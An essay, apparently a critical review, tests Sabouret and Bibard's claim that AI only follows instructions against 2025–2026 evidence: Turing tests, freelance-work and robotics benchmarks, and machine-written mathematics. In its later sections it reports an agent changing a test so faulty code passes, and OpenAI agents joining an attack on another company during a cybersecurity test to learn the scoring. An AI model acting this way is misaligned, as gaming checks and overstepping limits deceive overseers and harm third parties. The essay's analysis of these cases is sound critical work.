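| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without it | 38% |
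| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without it | 21% |

A score of 50% would mean that the judges couldn't tell the difference. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human far more often than the real person was. Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Judges chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, and ELIZA only 17%.

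The judges' approach supports Sabouret's view that the test doesn't measure intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Some judges judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a system seems, which is no longer the same as how intelligent it is.

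Sabouret might also point out that people wrote the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. The persona does account for some of the success, but GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received the same one, so the gap between 73% and 56% must come from the models. It would also be interesting to know how the human witnesses would have done with the same advice.

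### Three views of the name

The engineer Luc Julia, who helped create Apple's assistant Siri, thinks the name "artificial intelligence" was a mistake from the start. In *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, Julia and Khayat trace it to the 1956 Dartmouth conference. Its organisers proposed to work from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Julia says that the name described what researchers hoped computers would do, and that the field has "nothing to do with intelligence". He would keep the initials but make them stand for "augmented intelligence", because the technology extends the intelligence of the people who use it. This name suits a tool that helps doctors better than it suits AlphaGo, which played against Lee Sedol.

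Bibard didn't want to use the term "AI" in the book. He told Mermet that he spends his talks explaining that there is no artificial intelligence in the strong sense, only extraordinary calculation that people confuse with it. Sabouret persuaded him by explaining the term's history. He argued that it makes sense as the name of a research field with a particular past, even though people now often use it for digital technology in general.

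This may seem odd from someone who tells audiences that AI contains no intelligence, machine learning involves no learning and neural networks contain no neurons. It makes more sense given Andler and Khamassi's distinction between AI as a property that machines might have, as the research programme that tries to produce that property, and as the systems that come out of the research. Julia denies that the property exists. Sabouret agrees, but keeps the name "AI" for the research. He prefers to call the systems "AI programs" or "AI systems" because, as he said in the Altissia interview, calling them just "AI" encourages our habit of treating tools as people.

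Sabouret's three denials vary in strength. He is plainly right about neurons, because an artificial "neuron" is a calculation and contains no living cells. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Julia and Khayat imagine one that tells dogs from snakes by counting paws and checking for scales. Suppose it takes the number of paws and subtracts 4 if the animal has scales. A dog scores 4 and a snake −4, but a crocodile scores 0, so the program can't decide.

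It is harder to deny that AI systems learn. Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers improve, and one of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected describes intelligence as the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience". Sabouret is right that people set up the training, but that doesn't rule out learning, since people also set up schools. Whether the systems are intelligent depends on how intelligence is defined, and he and Bibard chose not to define it.

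Minsky's definition of AI, which Sabouret adopts, also causes trouble. It covers tasks that people do better than machines "for now". Sabouret finds this frustrating, because once a machine does a task as well as a person, the task no longer counts as AI. Nobody is amazed any more when a satnav finds a route, but it still uses AI. The definition also makes it too easy to be a sceptic, since AI can never catch up with people if every success stops being AI. In the Altissia interview, Sabouret gives a better definition of his own, calling AI the science of making machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. This leaves out "for now", so the satnav still counts, and it doesn't imply that the machine is intelligent.

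There is some evidence that the name matters. In experiments published in 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues described automated decision systems to about 1,000 people under various names, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. Sabouret's preference for "AI system" therefore seems sensible, but it is unlikely to change much, since people treated ELIZA as a person because it talked to them, and chatbots will still talk to people under another name.

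### Could a computer reproduce a brain?

Mermet challenged Sabouret and Bibard with the argument that a computer can reproduce human intelligence. On this argument, human intelligence comes from the brain, which is a network of neurons that work by electrical and chemical processes, and a computer can reproduce any such process.

Sabouret first replies that intelligence involves our emotions and our whole body, not only the brain. Bibard thinks overlooking this is the main flaw. He told Mermet that when a student began a sentence with "My brain...", he teasingly interrupted to say that if he saw 30 brains sitting on the desks, he would run away. He teaches people, and nobody has seen a human brain work without a body.

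They may be right about how people think, but this doesn't weaken Mermet's argument much. The body also works by physical and chemical processes, so Mermet could add it to the simulation. Sabouret seems to see this, since he is willing to grant the point about the brain and relies more on his second reply, that a computer would need an astronomical amount of computing time to reproduce all these processes.

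How much time a brain simulation would need depends on how detailed it has to be. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations per second if neurons could be modelled as simple units that send pulses. Modelling their electrical behaviour in detail would take about 10^22, and following individual molecules about 10^43. The largest supercomputers today manage roughly 10^18. Existing hardware may therefore be able to run the simplest simulation, if someone could supply the data about a real brain, but the molecular one would need a machine 10^25 times faster. Nobody knows which level of detail is necessary. "Astronomical" is right for the molecular simulation, but Sabouret gives no reason to think that so much detail is needed.

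Even if Sabouret is right about the cost, it limits only one way of building an intelligent machine. In the Ellipses edition, he himself insists that AI programs don't have to do things "like humans" and that their methods sometimes look nothing like what a sensible person would do.

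## Whether AI still does only the task people set it

Sabouret thinks each AI program does only one task. In the 2025 edition of his book, he writes that computers won't soon write their own programs for problems their designers didn't have in mind, because there are too many kinds of data to handle and too many rules to get right. He argues that no AI program can solve everything, since every problem needs its own program and suitable data. He compares this to a racing car, which nobody expects to beat eggs or do the washing.

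Sabouret also says that a machine, unlike the reader of an adventure gamebook, follows its instructions and decides nothing. He told Mermet that people step outside the frame while a machine stays confined to the past. He called this "coincided", a word he took from the philosopher François Jullien, who writes about how people break out of an order that has become too settled.

### One program for many jobs

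AlphaGo plays only Go, which fits the claim that every problem needs its own program. The claim fits language models badly, because people use the same one to translate a letter, plan a holiday and repair a spreadsheet. ChatGPT had been out for six months when Sabouret said in the 2023 Altissia interview that AI programs weren't capable of "adapting to very diverse tasks". He could reasonably have replied that a program may be able to talk about every subject without being able to do the work.

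Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI agents could do freelance work. They collected 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers, in fields as different as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and some took more than 100.

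An agent gets the brief and the files and must hand in finished work. People then compare its version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed checklists often weren't enough, because a design can meet every item and still fall below professional standards. Sabouret's argument about data and instructions should be strongest here, because no program could reliably score this work.

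In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which was good evidence for Sabouret's view. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model, about twice the score of either the company's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues set aside for scoring, that is a rise from about 6 successes to about 95 in thirteen months.

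The same model attempted all these projects, and no engineer had to rewrite it between a building and a video game, so each problem no longer needs its own program. Sabouret's point about data holds up better, because developers train these models on material from a huge range of fields. The model also failed on more than half of the projects, and the test leaves out physical work and any work that requires dealing with other people.

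Sabouret's forecast about computers writing programs for new problems has proved less accurate. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing. According to the filing, the company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Sabouret describes machine learning as a program that writes programs, and a language model now writes much of the code at a company that builds such programs.

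Sabouret could reply that Claude is still doing its own job, because Anthropic designed it to write code. But if that job is to write code for any problem someone can describe, it covers almost every problem, and the claim then rules out almost nothing.

In most of these jobs, a person at least explains what to do. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, gives no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn how each game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track them. Sabouret thought computer scientists would have to describe the rules of chess before a program like AlphaGo could learn it. These games are much simpler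 than most real situations, but the model worked out their rules without being given a description.

### Making the sandwich

Luc Julia once said that intelligence means knowing both how to make a sandwich and how to win at Go, and Sabouret called this "absolutely true" in the Altissia interview. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company's robot made a peanut butter sandwich in December 2025, scooping up the peanut butter with a knife and spreading it. The paradox in the title is that playing chess is easier for machines than picking up a chess piece. Physical Intelligence attributes this partly to a lack of data. People can't put most of their physical skills into words, so text from the web contains little about them.

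The sandwich was one of 15 challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had set that September. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson says he had expected the hardest ones to take a year or more, but the company completed 11 of the 15 within months. The company had already trained a model on many robot tasks, and it trained that model further for each challenge, usually with less than nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Holson warns that changing the table, the lighting or the sock might make them fail.

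This is close to what Sabouret describes, since each task needed its own data. But the earlier general robot training mattered too. When Physical Intelligence trained a model on the new data without it, the model failed at every task.

General-purpose language models have since overtaken systems designed to control robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks programs by how well they control robots, and in November 2026 language models took the first two places. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

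Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It played every melody correctly on a toy piano and always got the right sum on an abacus.

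The models did badly at household chores. In 90 attempts, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. Sabouret's joke about the racing car that can't do the washing still applies, at least to laundry. But the models had written their own notes and code for tasks they had only just practised, which is very close to what he said computers wouldn't soon do.

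Some of a robot's skill still comes from a specialised program. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had trained beforehand.

Julia's remark was well chosen, because physical work is a good place to look for the limits of today's AI. But it also puts Sabouret in an awkward position, because he should now either give the robot some credit for intelligence or, if he says that it only calculates, accept that making a sandwich was no more a test of intelligence than winning at Go.

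### Leaving the frame

After Mermet showed him ChatGPT's attempt to guess the contents of his book with Bibard, Sabouret said that machines stay confined to the past, and he called the attempt further proof that only people go beyond an existing framework. Mermet had told ChatGPT what the two men taught, that Sabouret researched multi-agent systems, and that they had decided to write a book called *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique*. When Mermet asked for a summary, ChatGPT suggested a book about the definition of intelligence, the effects on work and the economy, ethics and responsibility, and the governance of AI. Sabouret said that this looked nothing like their plan.

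ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence, because it had to guess the book's contents from two job descriptions and a title, and the best guess from those is a typical book on the subject. Most people would probably have guessed much the same, but Mermet didn't report asking any. The guess was also fairly close. Sabouret said that one chapter touches on work and that the book does discuss responsibility, although it means the responsibility of people.

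The answer does illustrate a real tendency of models trained to produce probable text, which often give conventional answers when they have little information. For a fairer test, Mermet could have asked the same question of people who hadn't read the book, or given ChatGPT the full text and asked what was original in it.

Unsolved mathematical problems are a much better test, because nobody has written down the answers for a model to copy. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model mostly received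 a single prompt for each problem, so people weren't guiding it through the proofs.

These results refute the claim that machines are shut in the past, if that means they can only repeat or rearrange what people have already found. AlphaGo was already a problem for this reading, since Sabouret's own introduction says it played a move no human had anticipated.

In *AI posts*, the computer scientist Varoquaux asks how much of this mathematics is borrowed. Some researchers used OpenAI's tools to explore ideas they hadn't finished, and now recognise those ideas in the company's results. If the model got the ideas from them, they deserve credit. But a model that completes a proof the researchers couldn't finish has still gone beyond what it received, and human mathematicians build on unfinished work all the time.

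Sabouret might mean something more demanding by "leaving the frame". People chose the 4,000 problems, and a proof has to follow from assumptions that mathematicians already accept. Georg Cantor, whom Sabouret uses as an example of great intelligence, gave other mathematicians new questions to ask through his work on infinity. Solving a famous problem doesn't show that a model can do that. However, very few people can do it either, so it would be an odd way to separate human intelligence from machines. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) quotes the mathematicians advising OpenAI as calling the papers "the beginning, not the completion".

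### Following the code and following its authors

The idea that a machine only follows instructions is older than the computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine Babbage had designed but never built, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Sabouret makes the same point in his gamebook.

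In 1950, Alan Turing replied to Lovelace that the machines she knew about had given her no reason to expect more, but that this didn't show what later machines could do. He answered the objection that a machine never does anything new by saying that a person's original work may also develop from what teachers taught them. He also rejected the claim that a machine can't surprise us, saying that machines often surprised him because he gave them instructions without working out everything that followed. He called it a mistake to assume, as people often do, that someone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

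Surprise alone doesn't prove much, because dice rolls are surprising too. Turing's discussion of learning machines is more useful. He asked how a machine could learn if its rules never changed, and answered that learning changes only the less basic rules. In Sabouret's version, the author's instructions stay the same while the reader rewrites other pages of the gamebook, and Sabouret concludes that the author remains in charge. Turing expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what happened inside it, which better describes today's language models.

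The claim that a machine follows its instructions mixes two ideas. One is that the computer runs its code exactly as written, which is true of every AI system, apart from hardware faults. The other is that it does what its programmers intended, which wasn't reliably true even of simple programs. For example, Sabouret's own sketch of column addition never adds the carry to the next column, so a computer that followed it perfectly would get some sums wrong.

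An ordinary bug usually produces nonsense or stops the program, but an AI agent can depart from its developers' intentions and still be very effective. If a programmer asks an agent to make a failing test pass, it might repair the program, or it might change the test so that the faulty program passes. The computer runs the model's code correctly in both cases, but the programmer wanted the repair. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that many of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company during a cybersecurity test, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

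Varoquaux writes that, unlike traditional programs, agents define their own sequences of actions. The gamebook comparison doesn't fit them, because a gamebook's author lists the options, such as opening the chest or leaving it shut, and writes a page for each, while nobody writes a page for every action an agent might take. If we refuse to call what the agent does "deciding", we need another word for how it comes to take one action when its authors' instructions left many possible.

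Sabouret would probably reply that people built the models, chose the data and set the goals, so any intelligence in the results still comes from people. This reply is inferred from his general position, but it fits his remark in the Altissia interview that no AI program works "by itself". It is also largely correct about people's role, since OpenAI's staff chose the mathematics problems and Anthropic's engineers still direct Claude's work.

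This defence replaces a claim about what machines can do with a claim about where they came from, which would be just as true of a system that could do every human job. People may also set the overall goal but not the steps towards it, and the attack that METR investigated was a step they hadn't set. Crediting people for AI doesn't help us predict which tasks it will fail at or whether it will behave as they intended.

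### A tool, and who answers for it

Sabouret concludes in the Altissia interview that AI is a tool, neither good nor bad, and that we should fear its misuse. He imagines an algorithm that makes decisions from medical images. A hospital could acceptably use it to give a doctor a recommendation, but it would be wrong to let the same algorithm trigger an operation automatically, perhaps even without the patient's consent. He compares AI to nuclear physics, where governments have to regulate the misuse but not the science. He also worries that excessive use of energy-intensive methods such as deep learning will damage the environment, regardless of how intelligent the programs are.

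Sabouret's view that responsibility stays with people doesn't depend on AI doing only the task people set it, either. He and Bibard argue in their book that it makes no sense to call an AI system responsible, and he told Mermet that the book is about human ethics and responsibility. We already hold dog owners responsible for bites they didn't order. If a company knows that its agents sometimes do things nobody intended, it has more reason to test and supervise them, and less excuse to blame them when something goes wrong.

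AI is a tool in the sense that people make AI systems and use them for their own purposes. But the word "tool" is misleading if it suggests that someone is always guiding the work. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as able to run loosely defined engineering work for days, and nobody can watch every step of that.

Sabouret's focus on misuse depends most on the claim that machines follow their instructions. If they always did what people intended, harm could come only from bad intentions or bad judgement about what to ask for. But the agents in METR's investigation did harm that nobody had asked for. Sabouret could say that giving such agents so much freedom is misuse. His medical example suggests that he uses the word this broadly, because the hospital needn't mean any harm. With that broad meaning, though, anyone who fears misuse also has to worry about what the systems might do without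 being told.

Sabouret and Bibard want to keep a person in any system that makes decisions, and one of their reasons comes from a debate about accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in very complex systems, such as nuclear power stations. The psychologist Karl Weick put more emphasis on how people notice trouble early and improvise. Sabouret told Mermet he was particularly interested in Bibard's idea that people are fallible but can adapt and recover from a catastrophe. He considers this crucial to the difference between people and AI.

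This argument gets weaker as AI systems get better at unfamiliar problems, because a person may no longer be the most likely to solve them. Sabouret and Bibard's other reason, that a person can stop a stupid or dangerous decision, gets stronger when a capable system can pursue something its developers never wanted. But a person can stop such a decision only if they understand what the system is doing and have time to step in.
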